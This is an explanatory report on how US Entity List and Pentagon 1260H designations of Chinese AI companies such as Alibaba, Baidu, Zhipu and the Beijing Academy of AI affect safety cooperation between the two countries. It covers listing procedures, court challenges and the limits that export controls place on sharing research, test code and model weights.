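# How Military-Linked Designations of AI Companies Affect Safety Cooperation Between Rival Countries

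## Military-linked lists and the safety cooperation they touch

In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on an export blacklist. The academy is a non-profit institute that takes part in international dialogues on AI safety. Anyone sending it American technology now generally needs a government licence, which officials refuse by default. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the academy was listed because it had sought American goods in support of China's military modernisation and had developed large AI models "for defense purposes".

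A designation, or listing, is an official act that names a company or institute as tied to a foreign military or as a security risk. Its consequences may be legal or only reputational. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, states in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) that a foreign organisation can be added to the export blacklist without having broken any American export rule.

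Listings matter for AI safety because the United States and China, which treat each other as military rivals, also face some of the same dangers from AI. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). But several of the Chinese companies that Western researchers might work with on those dangers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, are on at least one American list.

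### The American lists

Four lists matter most. Two of them work through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge need an export licence.

| List | Who runs it | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS, in the Commerce Department | Sending a listed organisation items subject to the EAR without a licence. For some organisations this covers every such item, for others a narrower range. |
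| 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" | The Pentagon | Pentagon contracts with listed companies, since June 2026. Contractors also may not use these companies' AI products in Pentagon work without a waiver. |
| List of Chinese military-industrial companies | The Treasury | Buying or selling the companies' publicly traded securities, for Americans. |
| Military end-user list | BIS, in the Commerce Department | Sending a listed organisation certain specified items without a licence. |

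Only the two BIS lists directly restrict what a person may send to a listed organisation. The 1260H list mainly restricts whom the Pentagon may buy from. The lawyers Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026) point out in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* that the law that created the list attached no immediate consequence to a listing. Congress added the bans later, and from June 2027 the contract ban will also cover other suppliers' goods and services that include a listed company's products.

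The Treasury's list is narrower still. *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, guidance from the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), leaves Americans free to trade goods and services with the companies on it. For companies on the military end-user list, exporters need a licence only for items on a separate schedule, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 744*. But the list is not exhaustive, and the bureau expects exporters to make their own checks on companies that do not appear there.

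So the word "blacklisted" tells a researcher very little until somebody names the list. China keeps lists of its own.

### Military-civil fusion, and the denials

The United States mainly justifies military-linked listings by citing military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian companies and the armed forces. Xi Jinping raised it to formal state policy. According to Kobes and colleagues, the Chinese state directs civilian companies to do research with military applications, encourages or requires them to transfer technology to defence programmes, and brings civilian suppliers into military logistics.

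This worry applies especially to AI, because the same model can serve a civilian user and an army. *AI entanglements*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, says Beijing regards AI as a key military technology for defeating a superior and more experienced opponent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the March 2025 listings by saying that adversaries must not use American technology "to bolster their own militaries", in a statement quoted in *US slaps trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*.

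MERICS collected 36,951 English-language AI papers that Chinese and European researchers wrote together between 2017 and 2022. In 16,386 of them, or 44%, the Chinese side included an institution that the military controls or has close ties with. A researcher at the German armed forces' own university, for example, co-wrote a paper on extracting data from remote-sensing images with colleagues at a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). But MERICS also found numerous papers on medicine and the environment among the work with defence-linked universities, so the 44% figure, which is based on institutional ties, is a poor guide to what the research was about.

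Beijing and the companies reject the charge. When the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to the 1260H list in June 2026, the Chinese embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" (Associated Press, *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, BYD and Baidu to Chinese Military Companies List*, Emirates 24|7, 2026). Alibaba denied military ties and threatened legal action (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026). The Beijing academy had protested its own listing a year earlier. It told reporters that it was a private, non-profit scientific institution (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*) and stressed that its research is open to the public (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, in the state newspaper China Daily, 2025).

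The Pentagon's published grounds give the companies some basis for objecting. Its *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the same two-sentence explanation for Alibaba and Baidu. According to the notice, each company is indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees state-owned enterprises, and each counts as a contributor to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither entry mentions a weapon, a military contract or a military customer.

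An outsider cannot tell from the Pentagon's notice whether an affiliation with that ministry involves arms or ordinary regulation, though the Pentagon may well hold evidence that it does not publish. MERICS explains that the ministry supervises the "Seven Sons of National Defence", nominally civilian universities that supply research and staff to China's arms industry. Bucknall and colleagues record that it also houses the think tank that issued voluntary safety commitments, which several leading Chinese AI developers signed. A large Chinese AI company would have trouble avoiding the ministry.

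The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. The companies deny that they work for the army, but the American side also worries about what the Chinese state could require of them later, which no company's denial can settle. That worry applies to almost any capable technology company in China, so it is not enough by itself to distinguish a dangerous research partner from a harmless one.

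### Four kinds of safety cooperation

Safety cooperation is work across borders to reduce dangers from AI that both sides face, through joint research, shared testing, model access and incident warnings. The effect of a listing depends heavily on what the two sides exchange, because export law applies different rules to published papers, unpublished code and visiting scientists.

In joint research, the partners exchange ideas, drafts, data and code, and often people, through visits and doctoral posts. The finished paper raises few problems once it is published, because information openly available to the public falls outside the EAR. What the partners learn from one another during the research is a harder problem, and MERICS warns that this can involve meaningful transfers of knowledge. American and Chinese researchers have plenty of such contact. China overtook Britain in 2017 as American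 researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers, by the count that Bucknall and colleagues cite, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues also identify a risk specific to safety research, which is that some safety techniques also make models perform better. One example they give is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

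Partners in shared testing exchange test questions, the software that runs them, results, and sometimes the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents as the first collaboration of its kind. Both companies are American, and the methods themselves become sensitive when the partners are from rival countries. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the instruction to "think step by step", which is useful to testers, also made models markedly better at many tasks. A test of whether a model can attack computer networks may expose knowledge that a government guards, whereas a test for biased or false answers exposes much less.

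A company can give outside researchers access to a model in two ways. It can let them send questions to a model on its own servers, in which case only questions and answers cross the border, and the company can end the arrangement at any time. Or it can hand over the weights, the trained numbers that make the model work. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and test without the maker's consent, and nobody can recall those copies. The Entity List restricts what goes *to* a listed organisation, so an American who downloads a Chinese model and studies it at home is in a very different position from one who sends a model to Beijing.

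An incident warning reports that a model did something dangerous or that somebody found a way around its safeguards. It may describe the problem in general terms or include the working attack so that others can check their own systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of American AI developers that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to share information on risks and safety. There is much less sharing across borders. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for cross-border risk notices, case sharing and joint exercises in fewer than 30% of them.

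Bucknall and colleagues rate common standards for reporting incidents among the easier subjects for rivals to cooperate on, because the parties mostly write down what both already know. They rate joint work on evaluations among the harder ones. The World Internet Conference's assessment fits that ranking. Its list of contributors includes staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the security company 360, all from corporate groups on the 1260H list, alongside experts from Cambridge, Southampton and the British Standards Institution. The assessment is a public document and contains no model or test software.

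### How a listing reaches safety work

A listing can affect safety cooperation through law, caution, funding and diplomacy. The legal effects are the easiest to trace. If an American laboratory wants to send the Beijing academy unpublished test software that is subject to the EAR, it needs a licence, and the presumption is that BIS will refuse. The laboratory may also need a licence to show controlled source code to one of the academy's Chinese employees visiting California, because this may count as a "deemed export", a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States.

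Caution can lead organisations to give up contact that the law allows, which is called over-compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security says American companies may deal with an organisation on the Entity List, but it attaches a "Red Flag" to "transactions of any nature" and recommends that companies proceed with caution. According to Kobes and colleagues, a 1260H listing is a warning sign for exporters too. They advise checking whether the listed company is a military end user before providing it with anything subject to the EAR, and they name research collaboration as one place where the risk arises. A university lawyer who reads such advice has an obvious reason to refuse a joint project, because refusing does the university little noticeable harm, while a mistake can bring civil or criminal penalties. Some American politicians want the listings to have this wider effect. John Moolenaar,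 who chairs the House committee on China, called the June 2026 additions "a warning to American businesses", as quoted in FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026).

The 1260H list can also affect safety work through funding. The ban on listed companies' AI products in Pentagon work appears to cover a contractor who runs one of Alibaba's models as a comparison in a safety test, unless the Secretary grants a waiver. Congress has gone further in biotechnology, where the law restricts the use of federal contract, grant and loan money for certain companies' equipment and services. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) ties the newly listed biotechnology companies to those limits. The AI ban covers only work under Pentagon contracts, but anyone who wants to extend it to research grants could use the biotechnology rules as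 a model.

The lists' effect on diplomacy is harder to establish. Kim (2026) reported that the Pentagon issued its updated 1260H list in February 2026, withdrew it within minutes, and issued it again in June, after summit talks between the United States and China. DLA Piper (2026) compared the two versions and found them almost identical; the notable difference was that the June list kept two Chinese memory-chip makers. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that officials weighed the list against the talks. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026) judged that the June announcement risked new friction with Beijing. If China's government responds to such an announcement by postponing official meetings, safety work can suffer even between organisations that are on no list.

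## How an AI company is listed and how it gets off

The Pentagon could issue, withdraw and reissue its 2026 list because it needs no other agency's vote. The deputy secretary of defense determines which companies meet the legal definition. But several agencies vote on each name for the Entity List. The two lists also use different legal tests, so a company can get off one and stay on the other.

### The Entity List: a committee votes

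An interagency body called the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List and who comes off. The Commerce Department chairs it. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also sit on it, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an addition goes through these steps:

1. A member agency proposes a name to the chair, who circulates the proposal.
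2. The members vote within 30 days, unless all of them agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a name.
3. An agency that dislikes the result can take the matter to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President.
4. BIS drafts the new entry and publishes it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

To list an organisation, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that it has taken part in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. BIS adopted this test in August 2008. The rule (Federal Register, 2008) gives five non-exhaustive examples of conduct that could justify a listing, including supporting terrorism and obstructing American checks on how a buyer uses goods.

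This standard is easy to meet. "Foreign policy interests" can cover many matters unrelated to the military, and the word "risk" lets the committee act on what an organisation might do later. The procedure does not require the committee to warn the organisation or hear its side before publication.

Getting off the list is harder than getting on it, because removal requires a unanimous vote. A listed organisation can write to the chair with its reasons, and the agencies then vote under the same 30-day limit. If Commerce, State and Energy all agree that a Chinese laboratory no longer belongs on the list, the Defense Department can still block the removal by itself. One of the other three could escalate the case to more senior bodies, which do not have to be unanimous, but it would have to consider a Chinese laboratory worth the dispute. The committee's reply need only state the decision, and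 the organisation cannot appeal through the export regulations' ordinary procedure.

The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. PolicyRisk's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade* reports a removal that took effect on 10 November 2025 and covered one company and six of its aliases.

### The 1260H list: a definition that keeps widening

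Congress first told the Pentagon to name "Communist Chinese military companies" in 1998. It has since broadened the criteria, as Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). In 2004 Congress extended the definition to companies linked to Chinese government ministries. In 2021 it created the 1260H list and added a category for contributors to military-civil fusion. In December 2024 it made affiliation with certain Chinese bodies enough for a listing.

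To be listed under the current law, a company must do commercial business, operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and have one of two kinds of military tie. The first is being owned by, controlled by, affiliated with or an agent for one of many specified bodies. These include the PLA, the police and the Ministry of State Security, but also the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the commission that oversees state-owned enterprises. The second is being a "military-civil fusion contributor". A company can qualify as one through affiliation with many of the same bodies, by knowingly receiving certain state aid, by being based in a military-civil fusion zone, or by holding a military production licence.

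A company's place on the list depends almost entirely on the word "affiliated", which Congress defined as "in close formal or informal association". Such an association need not involve shares, a contract or any payment.

The Pentagon must revise the list at least once a year until the end of 2030. It sends Congress a classified and an unclassified version and publishes the unclassified one. Since the 2024 amendment, it must also publish a justification for each company. The last two lists came 17 months apart, on 7 January 2025 and 8 June 2026. The June update expanded the list from 134 companies to 188 (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

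It also removed ten names, but the published notice gave no reasons for the removals. A listed company that wants to be removed can email the Pentagon a request for reconsideration with supporting evidence. The Federal Register notice sets no deadline for the Pentagon to answer.

### The AI listings so far

These are the main listings of Chinese AI companies, with the reasons that officials published.

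| Date | List | Companies | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Entity List | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek, Hikvision, Dahua | Involvement in repression and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
| January 2025 | 1260H list | Tencent | None published at the time; in June 2026, indirect affiliation with the PLA |
| January 2025 | Entity List | Zhipu, a developer of large language models, and its subsidiaries | Advancing China's military modernisation through AI research |
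| March 2025 | Entity List | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Seeking American goods in support of military modernisation; developing large AI models for defence |
| March 2025 | Entity List | Subsidiaries of Inspur, a server maker | Helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military |
| 8 June 2026 | 1260H list | Alibaba, Baidu | Indirect affiliation with the commission for state-owned enterprises; affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
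| 8 June 2026 | 1260H list | Unitree, a robot maker | Indirect ownership by, and affiliation with, the same commission; state aid through its status as a "Little Giant" |

The Commerce Department listed the 2019 group over human rights, not military ties, so those companies gain little by proving that they have no military customers. The Pentagon has since added SenseTime and Yitu to the 1260H list, and its two sentences on SenseTime match those on Alibaba and Baidu. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese maker of open-weight models, is not on the June 2026 list.

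Since June, the Pentagon has removed WuXi AppTec, which does drug research and manufacturing for other firms, from the list after losing in court. Alibaba has won relief from one consequence of its listing but remains on the list.

### How loose a link is enough?

The published reasons for a listing are conclusions without evidence. Unitree's entry, which is typical, cites its status as a "Little Giant", a label the Chinese government has given to thousands of specialised smaller companies. The Pentagon treats the label as a sign that a company knowingly received aid connected with military planning, but the entry does not describe what aid Unitree received or what the armed forces got from it.

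The companies have mostly responded with flat denials. Alibaba wrote in its complaint that the "determinations have no basis in fact or law," according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*. It added that none of its directors has a military affiliation and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing. Zhipu likewise called its listing baseless. Tencent has been trying to get off the 1260H list since 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

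Lawsuits have given outsiders a rare look at the files behind the Pentagon's one-sentence reasons. WuXi's entry in the June notice reads that the company is indirectly owned by the commission for state-owned enterprises and indirectly affiliated with the PLA and with the agency that oversees defence science. Behind it was an internal report dated 29 May 2026, which WuXi first saw after it had sued. The report gave three grounds:

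- A state-owned aircraft maker held a 5.32% stake in WuXi through an investment fund.
- WuXi had allegedly conducted five studies, or sets of studies, with universities that the defence-science agency supervises.
- A WuXi subsidiary in Shanghai had conducted one study with the PLA General Hospital.

The first ground appears to rest on a misread number. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), officials confused the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. A small fund can put 5% of its money into a big company and still own far less than 1% of it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reads the court's ruling as finding all three grounds factually deficient.

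The Pentagon had more success with DJI, a drone maker, though many readers will find the military link almost as remote. It argued that China's main economic planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. It also argued that the agency does planning work for the body in charge of wartime mobilisation and has a connection to the Central Military Commission. The Pentagon concluded that DJI was knowingly receiving assistance from the military planning apparatus.

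The evidence that DJI actually received the benefits was a news article, which also reported that DJI was one of 1,636 such centres. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia, writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the article was enough. Courts ask only whether a reasonable person could draw the conclusion from the evidence, and they defer to the agency's inferences. DJI objected that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell hold the same status and make products with military uses. Garcia replied that the Pentagon does not have to investigate every similar company before it lists one.

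The Pentagon's files on other companies may be stronger than its file on WuXi. Companies with the best arguments are the most likely to sue, and some of the Pentagon's evidence is classified. In DJI's case, the Pentagon blacked out its entire explanation of how the company contributes to China's arms industry. A partner deciding whether to work with Alibaba therefore cannot learn much from the public entry about how strong the case against the company is.

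### The court challenges

Xiaomi, the phone maker, won the first big case. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed it under the 1998 law. Under the rules at the time, the listing would have barred Americans from investing in the company. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. In March 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing. He read "affiliated with" to mean effective control or common ownership, and found no substantial evidence of either. He also noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon agreed to drop the listing that May.

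Xiaomi's main legal argument would be much harder to win today, because Congress has since added "close formal or informal association" to the statute. The appeals court in Washington has not yet decided how close that association must be. It also has not decided whether a "military-civil fusion contributor" must actually contribute something to the arms industry or need only meet one of the listed criteria. In DJI's case, the court assumed that contribution was a separate requirement because both sides agreed that it was. The contribution question matters for Alibaba and Baidu, since the public notice does not mention a contribution by either company. Answering it would not settle their cases, though, because affiliation with the commission for state-owned enterprises is a separate ground for listing.

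DJI lost most of its appeal on 14 August 2026 but won on the blacked-out explanation. The lower court had upheld the finding based on arguments from the government's lawyers, without looking at the classified version. Judge Garcia held that a court may judge an agency only on the reasons the agency itself gave. He sent that question back to the lower court, which may now read the classified file.

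DJI had also complained that the Pentagon gave it no warning. That argument failed because DJI claimed only that the listing had largely shut it out of its trade, which was hard to maintain for the market leader in drones. Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on a different theory. Garcia (2026) reasoned in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that a listing triggers the constitutional right to due process because it both damages a company's reputation and automatically excludes it from certain government contracts. He drew on a 1971 Supreme Court case about a police chief who had posted notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a named woman. She too had suffered a public stigma together with a loss of legal rights.

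The Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a listing final. The Pentagon objected that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties. Garcia answered that the Pentagon had not explained how a publicly traded company that already knew it was under scrutiny could do this. But he left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon redoes the procedure, and the Pentagon had in any case listed Hesai again in June.

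Hesai's history also shows that getting a listing withdrawn does not always get a company off the list. In 2024 government lawyers concluded that they could not defend the original listing, according to a Financial Times report that WTTL cites. On 15 October of that year the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one with more evidence.

WuXi has done best so far. It sued on 11 June 2026, and on 7 August Boasberg barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continued. His opinion opens, "A scarlet letter sends a clear message: keep away." He wrote that Congress had created the list partly to warn others off, and that WuXi's customers and suppliers had promptly cancelled contracts. The Pentagon took the company off the list in November "without prejudice to relisting", according to Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*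 (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) reports that the judge had left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again if it explained its evidence accurately.

Alibaba, the first big AI developer to challenge its listing in court, sued in California on 23 June 2026. So far the case has mostly concerned one consequence of the listing, a rule that stops the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also work for a listed one. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist*, reported that all of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists had dropped it. Alibaba argued that the rule violated its freedom of speech. In July, with the Pentagon's consent, Judge Eumi Lee suspended the rule for Alibaba while she considered the matter. On 26 October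 the court ordered the government to stop enforcing it against companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The Hesai ruling may help Alibaba challenge the listing itself, but it does not bind a court in California.

Court challenges like those brought by Xiaomi and WuXi are of little help to Zhipu or the Beijing academy, which are on the Entity List. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the kind of judicial review those companies used. A constitutional claim may still be possible, but in practice a laboratory on the Entity List depends on the committee for removal.

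### Safety work under the two tests

A Chinese laboratory's safety work is not a criterion in either test. Under the 1260H definition, the Pentagon considers only a company's business and ties, so a company could publish the best safety research in China and still qualify for listing through an association with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Entity List test is more flexible, since the State Department could argue that cooperation with a particular laboratory serves American foreign policy. But no rule requires the committee to weigh that argument, and a single unpersuaded agency can defeat a removal request at the committee stage.

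Research partnerships can count against a company. Two of the Pentagon's three grounds against WuXi were joint studies, one of them with a hospital. The Pentagon could similarly cite safety papers that a Chinese AI company wrote with a defence-linked university. The court rejected the use of the studies in WuXi's case, so it is unclear how far this reasoning would apply in other cases, but a cautious company has a reason to avoid such partners even for harmless work.

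Removal from the 1260H list is usually slow. DJI petitioned, sued and appealed, and nearly four years after its first listing it had won only a further hearing. Hesai spent two and a half years getting a ruling that left it on the list. Xiaomi and WuXi got off within about five months, but each had a court order in a case where the government had little evidence on file. For the Entity List, a refusal may come quickly because of the 30-day limit, and the obstacle to removal is that the vote must be unanimous. A safety researcher planning a two- or three-year project with a listed partner should expect the listing to last at least as long as the project.

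## What the rules forbid and allow when working with a listed organisation

An American researcher can lawfully do a good deal with a partner on the Entity List, because the list controls what the researcher sends and does not ban contact as such. The export rules also start from permission. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, anyone may go ahead without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. To find out whether they do, the researcher works through four questions:

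1. Is the thing an item subject to the EAR?
2. Does it escape the rules as published information or fundamental research?
3. Who will receive it?
4. Does the recipient's entry on the Entity List require a licence, and how does BIS judge applications?

The Entity List does not apply to something that is not an item or that falls under an exclusion. Safety researchers get most of their freedom from the exclusions.

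### What counts as an item

*Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers nearly all items in the United States and nearly all items of American origin wherever they are, including software and technical knowledge. An item need not be sensitive to be covered. If it is not on the Commerce Control List, the schedule of goods and know-how that BIS watches most closely, it is labelled "EAR99". An EAR99 program can usually go to a Chinese company without a licence. But many Entity List entries require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, so sending an organisation listed on those terms even a short home-made script for scoring a model's answers requires one.

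The rules are looser for researchers outside the United States. A program written in Britain and sent to China generally becomes subject to the EAR only if controlled American software makes up more than a quarter of its value. Ordinary American code does not count towards that quarter, even when the recipient is on the Entity List. But a British laboratory that passes on the American code by itself needs the same licence as an American laboratory would.

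Information is subject to the EAR only if it is "technology". Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, explains that technology includes information necessary for the development or use of items the rules cover. An unpublished method for training a model not to flatter its users may well count as technology, though the observation that it flatters them probably does not.

### Published information and fundamental research

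The exclusion for published information is in section 734.7 of the regulations (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*, text in force in August 2026). Technology or software is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. Before publication, the exclusion also lets a researcher send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, to people doing fundamental research, or to the organisers of an open conference, provided the researcher intends to make it public if they accept it. Some encryption software and files for making gun parts stay controlled even after publication, but section 734.7 has no such exception for AI models.

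Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. Researchers can therefore discuss these results with a listed partner even before publication. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that an American company may join a research project with a university on the Entity List if the work stays within these limits. The Bureau was addressing universities, but section 734.8 does not limit the exclusion to them.

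American universities can rely on the exclusion for fundamental research more easily than AI companies can. In its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental, though evidence can rebut the presumption. Company research can also qualify, but if a company reserves the right to keep results as trade secrets, they do not qualify until it has cleared them for publication. Safety teams at AI companies that need a manager's approval to publish should assume that their unpublished results are subject to the EAR.

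The exclusion also covers only what the research produces. If a company supplies a confidential dataset to a joint project, the dataset remains subject to the EAR even though the findings are not. The exclusion does not cover physical objects either. In one of the bureau's examples, British and American universities studying the Marburg virus may discuss methods and results freely, but they need a licence to ship the virus.

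The protection depends above all on openness. Once researchers decide to withhold a result, even for security reasons, the withheld part becomes subject to the EAR. This is awkward for AI safety, where people often have good reasons not to publish everything.

### Who receives it

The Entity List applies when a listed organisation is a party to the transaction as buyer, intermediary, final recipient or user. It can also apply to the organisation's staff abroad. For visitors to the United States, a conversation or a look at a screen can count as a deemed export. Section 734.13 treats a deemed export as going to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

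The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs. So an engineer from the Beijing academy visiting California can run an American laboratory's compiled program without a licence, but would need a licence to take it home.

For licensing purposes, BIS treats a listed university's professors, but not its students, as part of the university. A student's enrolment there is still a red flag that calls for extra checks. An American company may hire a former employee of a listed organisation, also after extra checks.

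An unlisted, legally separate subsidiary is not covered by its parent's listing, but an American who supplies it with an item knowing that it will pass the item on to the parent breaks the rules. The Affiliates Rule would close much of this gap by extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. A project with such a subsidiary could therefore be lawful in December 2026 and need a licence a few weeks later.

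### What happens to a licence application

Each entry on the Entity List specifies how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications. The most common policy is a presumption of denial, which the Beijing academy faces. An applicant can argue that a transfer would make AI safer, but BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* does not direct officials to give that argument any weight.

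Exporters can often use standing permissions called licence exceptions, but almost none are available for exports to listed organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps one for safety, but it concerns civil aircraft and applies only to listed organisations in India and Pakistan.

BIS can also tell a particular exporter that it needs a licence for a recipient that is not on the list. It can give this "is informed" notice by telephone, as long as it sends a written version within two working days.

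On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a notice of this type to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a question to a model on its servers and gets a reply.

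### Six cases

Suppose an American researcher wants to work with a Chinese laboratory whose entry covers every item subject to the EAR and carries a presumption of denial.

| What the American does | Licence needed? | Where the doubt lies |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes an alignment paper | No | Data or code that the authors keep back |
| Speaks at an open workshop that the laboratory's staff attend | No | Whether the workshop is open in the legal sense |
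| Speaks at a closed technical meeting with them | Only for technology that is neither published nor meant for publication | What a promise of confidentiality does to the exclusions |
| Sends the laboratory unpublished test code | Yes, unless the code comes from open research and is due for release | Code that the researcher means to release only in part |
| Sends it unreleased model weights | Yes, in nearly all cases | Weights that a university is about to publish |
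| Privately reports a flaw in its open-weight model | Unclear | Whether the report is technology, and whether a delay in publishing matters |

**An alignment paper**, meaning one on how to make AI systems act as people intend, is the easiest case. The author may post it online or submit it to a Chinese journal, and may exchange drafts with a co-author at the listed laboratory as long as they intend to publish. This applies to any topic, even if the same knowledge would need a licence if it were kept as a trade secret. BIS advises researchers to assume that a Chinese scientist they talk to will later be questioned about anything of military value, but this advice is not binding.

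For a workshop to count as open, all technically qualified people must be eligible to attend, and attendees must be free to take notes. The organisers may charge a fee that reflects their costs. They may also limit numbers and choose participants on scientific merit, so even an invitation-only event can qualify. The workshop can be held in any country.

An event loses the legal protection if it bans note-taking. Organisers of a meeting between Chinese and American researchers might want such a ban so that people can speak frankly. A rule that only forbids naming who said what is less of a problem, because participants can still take notes and the bureau's test does not mention attribution.

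**A closed technical meeting** is not illegal in itself, but speakers cannot rely on the exclusion for open conferences. They can still present published work, or results of fundamental research that they intend to publish. Discussion of policy or company commitments is unlikely to count as technology. But if a company engineer explains to the laboratory's staff an unpublished safeguard that the company regards as proprietary, even a spoken explanation can count as an export.

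Organisers can hardly check each remark in advance. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, the engineers' association IEEE barred employees of listed organisations from closed technical discussions (IEEE, 2019). That is stricter than the regulations require when everything said is intended for publication, but much easier to administer.

**Unpublished test code** can be shared without a licence if the researcher plans to publish it. A university team that will release its code with a paper, for example, can send it to the listed laboratory beforehand. But testers often keep questions secret so that developers cannot train a model on the answers, and code that will stay secret needs a licence, like ordinary American software. If the team withholds only part of the test, only that part is subject to the EAR, and the team can share the rest. The team can also download the laboratory's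 open weights and run the secret questions in the United States, because the questions then never leave the country.

**Unreleased model weights** come under two sets of rules. A January 2025 regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a specific control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Open-weight models are exempt, and so are closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The rule also covers weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR, so it could apply to a European developer.

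In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule remains legally in effect until the department formally repeals it. This hardly matters for a listed laboratory, because the Entity List requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, and weights trained in the United States would be hard to classify as anything other than software or technology.

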